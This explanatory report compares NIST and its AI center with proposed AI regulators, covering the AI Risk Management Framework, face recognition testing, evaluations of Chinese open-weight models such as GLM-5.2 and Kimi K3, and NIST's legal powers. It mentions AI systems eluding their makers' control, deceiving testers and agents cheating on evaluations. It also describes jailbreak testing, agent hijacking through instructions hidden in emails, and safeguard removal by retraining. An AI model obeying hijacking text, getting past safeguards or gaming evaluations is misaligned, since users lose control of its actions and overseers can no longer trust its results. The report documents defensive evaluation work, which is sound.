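# Standards agencies and regulators for AI risk: the US National Institute of Standards and Technology compared with proposed new regulators

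## What is the difference between a standards agency and a regulator?

A standards agency is a public body that develops measurements, tests and technical guidance, which others may adopt or make binding. A regulator is a public body with legal power to set binding rules, demand information and punish or stop violations. For artificial intelligence (AI), the United States has a standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose small AI center tests advanced models when their developers agree. The country has no federal regulator responsible for reviewing those models, but lawmakers, companies and scholars have proposed several, some of which could block a model's release.

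The word "standard" causes much confusion because people use it for both voluntary and mandatory documents. The World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade uses it only for voluntary documents and calls mandatory ones "technical regulations", as the American National Standards Institute explains (ANSI 2022). American officials use the word more loosely. For example, the government calls its rule on mattress fires a standard, although companies are legally required to follow it.

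### Four functions

Using standards to keep a product safe involves four jobs: writing the standard, testing products against it, deciding whether the results are acceptable, and enforcing the decision. These jobs are easy to confuse because when people call a product "tested", they usually mean that somebody has found it safe.

A standard sets out what a product must be or do, and often how to check. Carnahan and Phelps (2018), in the NIST primer *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, use a water pipe to illustrate two types of standard. A performance standard specifies the pressure the pipe must withstand and lets the manufacturer choose the material. A design standard requires copper of a certain gauge, so the manufacturer can't use stainless steel. Carnahan and Phelps recommend performance standards where possible because they hinder innovation less.

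Testing only produces information. In the international vocabulary that the primer follows, a test "does not include an attestation", meaning a statement that the product meets the requirements. Someone has to read the test report and decide whether it does. Someone may also keep checking later products from the same line, which is called surveillance. Technical skill does not give a laboratory the legal authority to order an unwilling seller to stop.

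A product can also pass every test and still be dangerous if the standard covers the wrong things. In Carnahan and Phelps's example, a standard for a coffee pot's cord alone will not make the pot electrically safe, because the heating element can also give a shock.

### Who does what for a mattress

Mattress fire safety shows how different bodies can do these jobs. Between 2002 and 2005, bed fires started by an open flame killed an estimated 95 people a year in the United States. The mattress makers' trade association, the International Sleep Products Association (ISPA), asked NIST to lay the groundwork for a new fire standard. NIST researchers burned several sets of bedclothes and measured how intensely each one burned. They used the measurements to build a pair of propane burners that imitate burning bedding, so any manufacturer could expose a mattress to the same fire.

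They then had to find out how large a mattress fire could get without causing flashover. This is the main danger, and it happens when a room gets so hot that everything combustible in it ignites at once. The researchers measured how much heat it takes to ignite samples of furniture and curtain material, burned whole mattresses, and recorded the heat that reached different parts of the room. A mattress fire that peaked at about 600 kilowatts would reliably ignite soft materials almost anywhere in an ordinary bedroom. Below 400 kilowatts, the odds of flashover dropped substantially.

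None of this was legally binding. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), a federal regulator, wrote the rule. It announced in October 2001 that it was considering one, worked with NIST, the industry and a California state bureau, and had a binding standard in effect on July 1, 2007. CPSC set the limit at 200 kilowatts, half the level at which NIST had found that the danger dropped off. NIST could determine by experiment what a fire of a given size does to a bedroom, but CPSC had to decide how wide a safety margin to require of the industry.

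The manufacturers do the testing. According to ISPA's *Federal Mattress Regulations*, they also issue their own certificates of conformity, but children's mattresses need a test by a CPSC-accredited laboratory. The rules constrain manufacturers before a sale as well as after it. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *16 CFR 1633.5* (2006), a factory that builds to another firm's prototype must first burn a specimen of its own. If the specimen fails, the factory may not sell mattresses of that design until it corrects the fault and a new specimen passes.

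The commission handles enforcement, with mixed results. CPSC's *EVLWZL and Gunugu Mattresses Recalled Due to Risk of Serious Injury* (2026) announced the recall of about 670 mattresses that violated the fire standard. In a larger case, CPSC (2025) warned the public in October 2025 to stop using about 100,000 mattresses from Crayan, a Chinese seller that had agreed to a recall in June but then failed to provide the remedy. A regulator can have all the legal powers it needs and still struggle to enforce a standard once the product is in people's homes and the seller is abroad.

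NIST economists examined whether the arrangement saved lives by comparing bed fires with fires in upholstered furniture, which burns in much the same way but fell outside the new rule. Between 2005–2006 and 2015–2016, bed fires fell by 12% relative to furniture fires, injuries fell by 34% and deaths by 82%. The economists estimated that the rule prevented 65 deaths a year in 2015 and 2016. Their estimate deserves some caution because NIST also devised the test, but the comparison with furniture helps to rule out other explanations, such as the spread of smoke alarms. The estimate took a decade to produce because people keep a mattress for 10 to 12 years and the old ones had to wear out first.

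A single body can do several of these jobs. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars into walls with test dummies inside, publishes the data and prescribes national safety standards, as ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) points out in a comparison with AI. So a regulator may own a laboratory and do first-rate measurement, but it is a regulator because of its legal power.

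### NIST and its AI center

Congress founded NIST in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards to help American industry compete. By NIST's own account, American measurement then lagged behind that of Britain and Germany. Congress gave the agency its present name in 1988, according to Counsel Stack's *National Institute of Standards and Technology*, a legal reference page. It is now part of the Commerce Department, and its work ranges from atomic clocks to computer chips and earthquake-resistant buildings. NIST (2001) described itself as "a non-regulatory agency", and this is still accurate because it produces methods that other bodies turn into obligations.

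Those obligations can apply nationwide. NIST reports that all 50 states adopt its handbook of technical requirements for commercial weighing and measuring devices. Under the handbook, a typical gasoline pump in service may be off by no more than six cubic inches in a five-gallon test. NIST gives technical advice on amendments to the handbook, but a separate council votes on them.

NIST's AI center has had three names. It began under President Joe Biden as the AI Safety Institute (AISI). In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), still within NIST. Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) had reported a few days earlier on a draft announcement that kept the word "safety" and left the center's responsibilities largely unchanged. On September 29, 2026, according to the White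 House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". By October 12, when Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) appeared, the center had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

Giella (2026) explains in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the president's order gives "superintelligence", the new term in the latest name, the definition that federal law already gave to artificial intelligence. The term therefore covers ordinary software too, although in the industry it means machines that surpass human beings.

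According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center's mission is to be the industry's main point of contact in the government for testing and research. It helps to develop guidelines and voluntary standards, makes voluntary agreements with developers, and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. Its duties also include representing American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". That last duty would be awkward for a regulator. The center's legal status is also unsettled. A House committee advanced a bill to write it into law only in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

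### Frontier models and the dangers that reviewers test for

An AI model is a program that gets its abilities from training on large amounts of data rather than from rules that a person wrote. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Which models qualify changes over time, so a law that applies to frontier models has to define which ones it covers, and each law or bill defines them differently.

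Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which Trump signed on June 2, 2026, draws one such line. It defines a "covered frontier model" as one whose hacking ability passes a certain threshold on a classified set of tests. The director of the National Security Agency, the government's signals intelligence service, decides whether a model qualifies after consulting other officials. Outsiders cannot check where the line is because the tests are classified. The tests cover only hacking, so a model with extensive knowledge of pathogens but mediocre hacking ability would fall outside the category.

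Reviewers worry first about what people could do with a model. A model that is good at finding and exploiting software flaws can help a bank repair its systems or a criminal break into them. One with expert knowledge of biology or chemistry might help an untrained person make a weapon. NIST names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples of the "demonstrable risks" the center focuses on.

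Another worry is that a model might, of its own accord, deceive the people who test it, evade their oversight, or take actions that nobody asked for. In September 2026, after alarming reports of AI systems that eluded their makers' control, Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, ABC News reported. Covert behavior comes up in the center's mission only in connection with adversaries' systems, which might contain backdoors (hidden ways for an outsider to get in or take control). The center's researchers have gone somewhat further, writing about AI agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves, cheating on evaluations. Still, a reviewer who looks only for hacking skill and weapons knowledge could miss these behaviors.

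### Evaluation and approval

Pre-deployment evaluation means testing a model before its public release, whether or not anyone can act on the result. The center already does this. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, which announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, reported that the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. The company decides how to respond to a bad result, and the announcement referred to "voluntary product improvements".

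Pre-deployment approval, or licensing, is a legal rule that a model may not be released until a reviewer permits it. It differs most clearly from evaluation when the reviewer is slow or unsure, because a developer subject only to evaluation can release the model anyway, with tests half finished or findings in dispute. If approval is required, the developer must wait and bear any losses from the delay.

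Executive Order 14409 keeps to evaluation. It directs officials to design a voluntary framework in which developers can give the government access to a covered frontier model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. It also rules out reading that section as authority for "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This limits what officials may do under the order, but Congress could still pass a licensing law.

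The mattress rule falls between the two. A mattress must meet the fire limit by law, but no official has to approve it before sale. The maker tests and certifies it, and the commission steps in if there turns out to be a problem. A binding rule for AI could work in the same way, without a license. But the mattress rule depends heavily on a single public limit, 200 kilowatts, that anyone with the right burners can test against, and frontier AI has no agreed equivalent.

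NIST currently writes guidance on testing AI. Developers test their own models and let the center test some of them, and each developer decides whether the results are good enough to release its model. No federal reviewer can overrule that decision before release. Some people would keep this arrangement and give the center more money and staff. Others want to move the decision to a new regulator, or to a body that the industry funds and the government supervises. NIST could still design the tests while another body judges the results, as happened with mattresses. The dispute is about which of the four functions each body should hold for advanced AI, and above all about who should have the power to block a release.

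## How does NIST evaluate AI systems?

NIST writes standards and tests products, and it does this for AI in three ways. It publishes a general guide that organizations use to examine their own systems. It runs public tests in which many companies submit the same kind of product. Its AI center examines individual models, mostly to learn how well they can hack and whether they would help someone make a weapon.

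### The AI Risk Management Framework

The AI Risk Management Framework is a voluntary guide to identifying, measuring and managing the risks of AI. Congress ordered NIST to write it, and NIST published it in January 2023. It divides the work into four functions, called Govern, Map, Measure and Manage, and lists 72 outcomes for organizations to aim for, but it doesn't give them a pass or fail result. The outcomes have to be very general because the framework is meant for any AI system, from a spam filter to a frontier model.

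Suppose a police department wants to buy software that compares a still from a security camera with a database of driver's license photographs. Under the Govern function, the department decides who is accountable for the system. It writes rules on which officers may run a search, trains them, and gives a named person the authority to stop the project. This work continues as long as the department uses the software.

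Under Map, the department describes the setting. The software is supposed to produce leads, not identifications. The stills will be grainy and shot from above, unlike the photographs in the vendor's demonstration. The people most at risk are those who look like a culprit. The culprit may not be in the database, in which case every candidate the software returns is innocent.

Under Measure, the department tries to quantify these worries: how often the software puts the wrong person at the top of the list, whether this happens more to some groups than to others, and how much worse it gets with bad images. The department should also write down the risks it can't measure, which might include how readily its own detectives will defer to a computer.

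Under Manage, the department uses the results to decide whether to go ahead. It might allow searches only for violent crimes, forbid arrests without independent evidence, log every search, and set an error rate at which it will switch the software off.

The framework sets no limit on false matches, and NIST says in the text that it does not prescribe risk tolerance. Two departments could follow every step, find the same error rates in the same software, and make opposite decisions about buying it. Leaving that decision to each organization is sensible for a guide with such a wide scope, but it means that an organization's claim to follow the framework is little evidence that its system is safe.

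NIST adapts the framework to particular uses by writing supplements called profiles. A July 2024 profile covers generative AI, which produces content such as text and images, and lists 12 risks that these systems create or make worse. A year later, the White House recommended in its AI Action Plan that NIST remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a topic page last updated the day after the president's renaming order of September 2026, still lists the framework under its original name. It also lists a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure.

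### Face recognition and tests on withheld data

A police department would struggle to measure those error rates itself, because it would need a huge collection of photographs with reliable names attached. NIST has such collections and has tested face recognition since the 1990s. A developer submits its program in a form that NIST can run but not read. NIST runs it on its own computers, using mugshots, visa photographs and other government images that the developer never sees. Withholding the images matters because a program trained on them could score well just by memorizing them.

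The programs do one of two jobs. In one-to-one matching, the program decides whether two photographs show the same person, as at a passport gate. In one-to-many matching, it searches a database for a face, as in the police example. Either way, it calculates how similar two faces are, and someone has to choose the threshold score that counts as a match. A stricter threshold produces fewer false positives, in which the program matches two different people, but more false negatives, in which it fails to match two photographs of the same person. To compare groups of people fairly, testers have to use the same threshold for every group.

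In December 2019, Patrick Grother, Mei Ngan and Kayee Hanaoka of NIST published a study of how the accuracy of face recognition programs varies between demographic groups. They tested 189 programs from 99 developers on about 18 million photographs of more than 8 million people. In one-to-one matching, many programs produced false positives 10 to 100 times as often for Asian and African American faces as for white faces. In American mugshots, false positive rates were highest for American Indians. False negative rates differed much less between groups, usually by a factor of less than three.

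The programs also differed greatly. Some from Asian developers showed no marked gap between Asian and white faces. The researchers suggested that more diverse training photographs might help, but they did not test this. In one-to-many searches, African American women tended to have the highest rates of false positives, but the researchers detected no gap in a few of the most accurate programs. The most useful result for a buyer is therefore that the amount of bias depends heavily on the product.

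Vendors kept submitting programs, and NIST published each one's error rates by demographic group, so companies could now compete on those rates. In June 2020, IBM left the facial recognition business and Amazon suspended police use of its product. It's hard to credit NIST's study with either decision, since both came amid the protests over George Floyd's murder and Amazon had not submitted its product to NIST.

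Buyers did not have to read the results. In January 2020, weeks after the study came out, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, for a theft he had not committed, after a search matched a store's security footage to his old license photograph. Kashmir Hill reported in *The New York Times* that the police were using a product with algorithms from two companies, and that NIST's study had included both algorithms. One case can't show that a demographic gap caused the false match, and any program would have trouble with a blurry still. But the department could have known about the risk, and Detroit didn't agree to bar arrests based on face recognition alone until it settled Williams's lawsuit in 2024.

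In July 2026, NIST extended its use of withheld data with a platform called the AI Technology Evaluation, which supplies exclusive data for grading models' performance in selected areas, according to *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026). Keeping data secret is harder with today's leading models than with face recognition programs, which run on NIST's computers. A company like OpenAI usually keeps its model on servers it controls, so NIST has to send the test questions there.

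### How the center tests a model

NIST's AI center downloads the open-weight models that Chinese companies often release and runs them on its own cloud servers. Anyone can download the weights of these models, which are the numbers that make up the trained model. The center uses OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through cloud services, according to NIST's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). For access to models that are not yet public, it depends on voluntary agreements with the developers.

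Safeguards, the training and filters that make a model refuse or block dangerous requests, make it harder to measure what the model can do. If a model declines to write attack code, the tester doesn't learn whether it could have. NIST reported in May 2026 that developers therefore often give the center versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. When the center tested American models for comparison with GLM-5.2, it had the outer filters turned off, but the models still had their trained refusals. The scores may therefore understate what those models could do for someone who got past the refusals. To test how well the safeguards work, the center uses the version that the public gets.

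Most of the tasks come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a scoring rule. The center prefers problems that a computer can mark. In a "capture the flag" exercise, for example, the model passes if it breaks into a practice system and finds a hidden piece of text. For software engineering, the center built PortBench, in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language and hidden tests check whether the new version works. The center keeps PortBench private for the same reason that NIST withholds its photographs.

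Testing a model on private benchmarks can change how it compares with others. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released V4 Pro in 2026, its own results put the model about level with American models that were two months old. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* put it level with OpenAI's GPT-5, which was eight months old. The center had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't pick the ones that made DeepSeek look bad, whereas DeepSeek had chosen which results to report. The gap doesn't prove that DeepSeek trained on public test questions, since the center's benchmarks also cover somewhat different skills, but it's a good reason not to rely on a developer's own figures.

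The center also has to decide how many tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, a model may use. A model that can use more tokens can try more approaches. In the V4 Pro evaluation, each attempt at a hacking problem was limited to a million tokens, weighted by type, and every model used tools through the same simple program. A criminal with more money or better tools might get more out of the same model.

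A model's score means little without other models' scores for comparison, and the choice of those models can affect the result. In September 2025, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. It also quoted Commerce Secretary Lutnick as saying that "American AI dominates". By May 2026, CAISI was reporting that DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost less than the closest American match, GPT-5.4 mini, on five of seven benchmarks. Lutnick's enthusiasm is a reason to read the announcements with some care, but CAISI published the cost result even though it favored the Chinese model.

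Some of the work is classified, which the agreements with developers allow. Evaluators from other agencies may take part, and they also give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), a group of government experts that the center convenes. NIST's own staff specialize in measurement, so for questions about weapons they need colleagues who know what a weapons program requires. The public can't check the methods or results of classified tests. The model reports that the center has published since 2025 are about Chinese models and include American ones mainly for comparison.

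### Turning scores into months

The center combines results from many benchmarks using a method from educational testing called item response theory. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability, θ, and each task has a difficulty, δ. The chance that a model solves a task depends only on the difference between them:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

If a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, the model has a one-half chance of solving it. The center estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit the record of which models solved which tasks. A task is rated difficult if only the strongest models solve it, so a model gets more credit for solving it than a raw percentage of tasks solved would give.

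The center then converts abilities to a scale on which every 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. In May 2026, V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. That 460-point gap multiplies the odds by 10^(460/400), or about 14, so GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time on a task that V4 Pro had an even chance of solving. To express a gap in months, the center plots the abilities of the leading models against their release dates and checks when American models reached the same level.

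This gives a clear answer, but it reduces everything a model can do to one number. V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 both scored 96% on one of the mathematics contests, while on PortBench V4 Pro got 44% and GPT-5.5 got 78%. "About eight months behind" averages a tie with a very large gap. The center also weighted five subjects equally: hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Someone who worries mainly about cyberattacks would want a separate figure for hacking, which the center gave in its next big report.

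### A full evaluation: GLM-5.2

Z.ai, a company in Beijing, released the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026. The center dated its report July 8, and NIST released it on July 17. By then the model had been available to download for a month, so the report could inform users and officials but not affect the release.

The center first checked its setup of the model by reproducing Z.ai's own results on two benchmarks. It ran a compressed version of the model because Z.ai seemed to be serving that version to its users. For the mathematics problems, it used a prompt that Z.ai recommended, which asked the model for an explanation, an answer and a level of confidence. Scores were 5–10% lower without this prompt.

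The table gives the percentage scores on seven of the nine benchmarks. The standard errors were about three points or less, except on PortBench, where they reached 5.4. DeepSeek V4 Pro's hacking score is an estimate from a subset of the problems.

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (attacks on a browser) | 21.4 | 57.2 | 38.1 | 40.7 | not tested |
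| CTF-Archive (hacking problems) | 39.3 | 65.6 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 32 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs) | 41.7 | 80.1 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 43.8 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 75.3 | 89.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 73.6 |
| FrontierScience (olympiad science) | 74.5 | 83.0 | 79.5 | 79.0 | 73.5 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 91.4 | 92.9 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 90.4 |
| OTIS AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 98.6 | 99.5 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 97.1 |

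All five models score near the top of the scale in mathematics and graduate science, so those rows barely help a reviewer tell them apart. ExploitBench separates them much better. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built it from 41 real flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages. The model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixed the flaw, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. It can earn up to 16 flags for each flaw. The easier flags are for steps such as crashing the software, and the hardest are for running any code the attacker likes.

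The center judged GLM-5.2 similar overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 of December 2025, and similar in hacking to Anthropic's Opus 4.6 of February 2026. That put it about six months behind the leading models in general but only four months behind in hacking. Z.ai had described the model's coding ability as roughly between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but on PortBench the center found it well below even Opus 4.6. The British government's AI Security Institute, in its own tests, also found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 on narrow hacking tasks, which is stronger evidence than a more precise result from either laboratory alone would be.

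To test the safeguards, the center then wrote 30 openly malicious requests for help with hacking and tried them both plainly and with jailbreaks, which are wordings designed to get around a model's refusals. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests, even with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But when the center gave it ten ExploitBench tasks, with up to 300 turns for each, the model never refused to build the attack. The refusals seem to depend on the user sounding malicious, which a criminal can easily avoid.

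GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models, and in more detail. The center scored whether the model complied and how much relevant detail it gave, but not whether the answers were right. The result is evidence of weak safeguards, but it does not show whether the model could help anyone make a weapon.

Another test measured agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document so that an AI agent will obey the attacker instead of its user. In September 2025 the center had found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as leading American ones to follow such instructions. GLM-5.2 did far better, resisting all 31 public attacks the center tried. The center then used an automated system to search for new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks longer than the other open-weight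 models, but not as long as the American ones. This search covered only one type of attack and one malicious task, and the center said only that the model was "probably" more robust.

All of the findings on safeguards are a best case. People who have a model's weights can retrain or alter it until it stops refusing harmful requests, and the center did not test any models altered this way.

### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

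The center moved faster with Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Moonshot made the model available on July 16, 2026 and planned to release the weights by July 27. The center and UK AISI published joint results on July 23, in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). This faster assessment was narrower. It covered only hacking, and because of how Moonshot hosted the model, the center and UK AISI could run only some of their usual evaluations.

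On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 did not reach the most serious stage, running code of its choice, on any of the 41 flaws, while the most capable models reached it on an average of 20.

The testers also used a cyber range called The Last Ones, a simulated company network with about 20 computers. A full attack on it has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of its ten attempts.

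The average makes this result look less worrying than the single success does. An attacker who can run the model repeatedly needs to succeed only once, so one success in ten attempts may be enough. With so few attempts, the result is also compatible, by standard statistics, with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. But the simulated network was easier to attack than a real one. It had no defenders, it did not penalize the model for setting off alarms, and its designers had made sure it could be breached. The testers concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

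The center's latest published evaluation is of GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released on August 14, 2026. According to Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, the center reported on September 17 that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model at hacking. These researchers work at Anthropic and ran their own tests. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed against Anthropic's safeguarded models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in that comparison, but the center had found a similar weakness in GLM-5.2.

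### Guidance on benchmarks and uncertainty

The center also writes guidance for others who test AI. This guidance is badly needed because, as NIST wrote in a post on measurement science, many evaluations don't state precisely what they measured, let alone whether the measurement is valid. Much of the guidance is in a series of documents numbered AI 800. The first, a draft guide for developers on preventing misuse of their models, dates from the center's time as AISI.

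AI 800-2 covers automated benchmarks, which a computer can run and mark without a person. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on a draft until March 31, 2026, and called its practices preliminary. They are meant to make evaluations valid, transparent and reproducible. Testers need to record many details, including the prompt. For example, anyone who reran the mathematics tests in the GLM-5.2 report without Z.ai's prompt would get lower scores and might blame the model.

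AI 800-3, which is about statistics, distinguishes between two meanings of a model's accuracy, according to Executive Gov. Benchmark accuracy is how well the model does on the questions in the test, while generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the larger population of similar questions. The two can differ, and testers need to calculate them differently.

GLM-5.2 scored 39.3% on the 285 hacking problems in CTF-Archive. If testers care only about those problems, the score is uncertain because the model may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. They can shrink this uncertainty as much as they like by running the test more times. If they want to know about hacking problems in general, there is also uncertainty from which 285 problems happen to be in the set, and rerunning the same ones won't reduce it. The usual formula for a random sample, the square root of 0.393 × 0.607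 / 285, gives 2.9 percentage points, which is the standard error the center reported.

ExploitBench results are harder to interpret. The center scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% with a standard error of only 0.9 points, which is very small for a test of 41 flaws in a single piece of software. The standard error probably reflects how consistent the model was on those flaws, and is little guide to how it would do on others. Two weeks after the date of that report, the joint assessment of Kimi K3 scored GLM-5.2 at 24% on the same benchmark. The difference is small in practical terms but nearly three times the standard error. A change in the set-up, which error bars don't usually cover, could explain it.

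AI 800-3 recommends considering generalized linear mixed models, which estimate each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty together and can treat the questions as a sample from a larger pool. The center uses a closely related method to combine benchmarks. These methods can estimate uncertainty more precisely than simple averages and reveal unusual questions, but only if their statistical assumptions are right. Many evaluators still use simple averages, which are easier to explain and harder to get wrong.

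According to NIST, AI 800-4 draws on workshops and a review of research to describe how organizations monitor AI systems after release and what makes that monitoring difficult.

In the fall of 2026, NIST began releasing new drafts in a series called SP 2400, which uses "super intelligence", or SI, in place of AI. One draft, on which NIST (2026) invited comments until December 18, catalogs attacks on AI systems and defenses against them, with a focus on agents. In October, the center and two security agencies also published guidance on accidents during testing. *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (gHale, 2026) describes ten voluntary practices for organizations that train and evaluate highly capable agents, especially unreleased ones with weakened safeguards, which are the versions the center requests from developers.

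NIST's most recent draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), covers how to measure uplift, the difference that a model makes to what people can do. Benchmarks can't measure this, because a model may answer biology questions well and still be of little use to a novice in a laboratory. Researchers can instead assign people at random to work on a task with or without the model, and compare their results. Such trials are slower and more expensive than benchmarks, and they have to use harmless substitute tasks because researchers can't ethically ask volunteers to make a real weapon. NIST published the draft on November 24 and is seeking comments until February 22, 2027.

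## What can NIST compel, and what can it not?

NIST cannot make an AI developer do anything. No statute lets it demand a model, order a change, delay a release or fine a company that won't cooperate. But it can subpoena witnesses after a building collapses, and some of its computer security standards are mandatory for federal agencies. Other bodies can also make its voluntary documents legally binding, and often have.

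### What the statutes authorize

NIST's general powers come from its organic act, the law that establishes it. The U.S. Code's *Establishment, functions, and activities* (2024) lists 13 functions and 32 more specific activities. NIST may assist industry, develop measurement methods, advise the government and cooperate with the states. It may also "test, calibrate, and certify standards and standard measuring apparatus". This lets it certify a laboratory's reference weights, but not decide whether a product is fit to sell.

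The list ends by permitting similar activities that the director thinks appropriate, and the act also allows "all actions necessary and appropriate" to its purposes. Those phrases are a weak basis for claiming that NIST can demand AI models, because the listed activities are things like research, workshops and the sale of reference materials. When Congress gave NIST subpoena power for building failures, it specified who signs the subpoenas and which courts enforce them.

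In 2014 Congress explicitly limited one part of NIST's work, the voluntary standards that help power companies and other critical infrastructure reduce cyber risks. In this work, NIST's director may not require anyone to use a particular product or design technology in a particular way. Congress also barred federal, state, tribal and local agencies from using information a company gives NIST for this work to regulate that company. Companies have more reason to describe their weaknesses frankly if regulators can't use the description to fine them. But Congress wrote this protection for work on infrastructure standards, so a developer that lends NIST an unreleased model for testing probably can't count on it and needs to negotiate its own terms.

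In January 2021, Congress gave NIST an AI mandate in section 278h-1 of Title 15 of the U.S. Code. It told NIST to support technical standards for trustworthy AI and to develop a "voluntary" risk management framework. In 2022, Congress also allowed NIST to set up testbeds, where researchers can study how AI systems fail or come under attack. The section imposes duties only on NIST, not on developers. Congress authorized $64 million for this work in fiscal 2021, rising to $93.7 million in 2025, and named no amount for later years. The mandate has no end date, and Congress can still fund the work from year to year.

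Both statutes let NIST make contracts, and the AI center's access to unreleased models depends on this power. A contract can bind only the developers that sign it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that NIST's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI left out other frontier developers and did not provide for public transparency about the tests. If a developer refused to sign, NIST could wait for the model's release, get access like any other customer, and publish its findings.

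### Mandatory standards for federal agencies

NIST also drafts Federal Information Processing Standards, which cover the government's own computer systems. Under a separate law, the Secretary of Commerce approves these standards and can make them compulsory for federal agencies, though the president can reject or change them. The law exempts national security systems.

One of these standards, FIPS 140, sets requirements for the parts of a product that encrypt data. Accredited laboratories test the products, and NIST and a Canadian agency validate the results. A federal agency that uses encryption to protect sensitive information has to use a validated product. Many companies get their products validated because the federal government is a very large customer. A company that doesn't want to sell to the government can ignore the standard.

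The secretary could perhaps use this power to set security requirements for AI that runs on agencies' computers. Those requirements might influence how developers build their models, but they could not stop developers from releasing a model to everyone else.

Unlike these mandatory standards, the AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary. A 2026 bill by Representative Ted Lieu in the U.S. House of Representatives would require federal agencies to use it, but it is unclear how much this would achieve. According to FedScoop, the 2024 report of a House AI task force that Lieu co-led said the framework "is not a standards document" because it sets only a "theoretical baseline". Since the framework sets no threshold that a system must meet, requiring its use would not stop an agency from buying an error-prone system.

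### Subpoenas after a building failure

NIST generally cannot compel anyone to act, and the most important exception came out of the attacks of September 11, 2001. The first engineers to study the World Trade Center's collapse had no authority to stop the steel from being recycled, and they waited months for the blueprints. In October 2002 Congress passed the National Construction Safety Team Act, which lets NIST investigate building failures that killed many people or could have.

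An investigating team may enter the site, inspect design and maintenance records, test the remains of the building and take them away. NIST's director can hold hearings, put witnesses under oath and subpoena evidence from anywhere in the country. If someone ignores a subpoena, the attorney general can ask a federal court to enforce it, and the court can punish further refusal as contempt. In 2022 Congress gave these investigations priority over civil suits. They already had priority over most other federal investigations, but they still give way to criminal ones.

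NIST can investigate why a building collapsed, but it can't require anyone to build differently. Under *Construction*, a one-sentence section of the U.S. Code, it has no authority to require building standards, codes or practices. After the World Trade Center investigation, NIST recommended changes to building codes. The International Code Council, a private body that writes model codes, accepted some of them, including an extra stairway in buildings taller than 420 feet. The stairway became a legal requirement only where a state or city adopted the new code.

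The act covers building failures, so NIST could not use it to investigate an AI model that broke into a company's network. But it shows that Congress can give NIST compulsory power to investigate without making it a regulator. A similar law for AI would let investigators obtain a developer's logs after a serious incident instead of relying on the developer's account. However, developers now show the center their unreleased models voluntarily, and they might be more guarded with an agency that could later subpoena them. The power would also apply only after an accident, so it would not stop the release of a dangerous model.

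### From recommendation to fraud case

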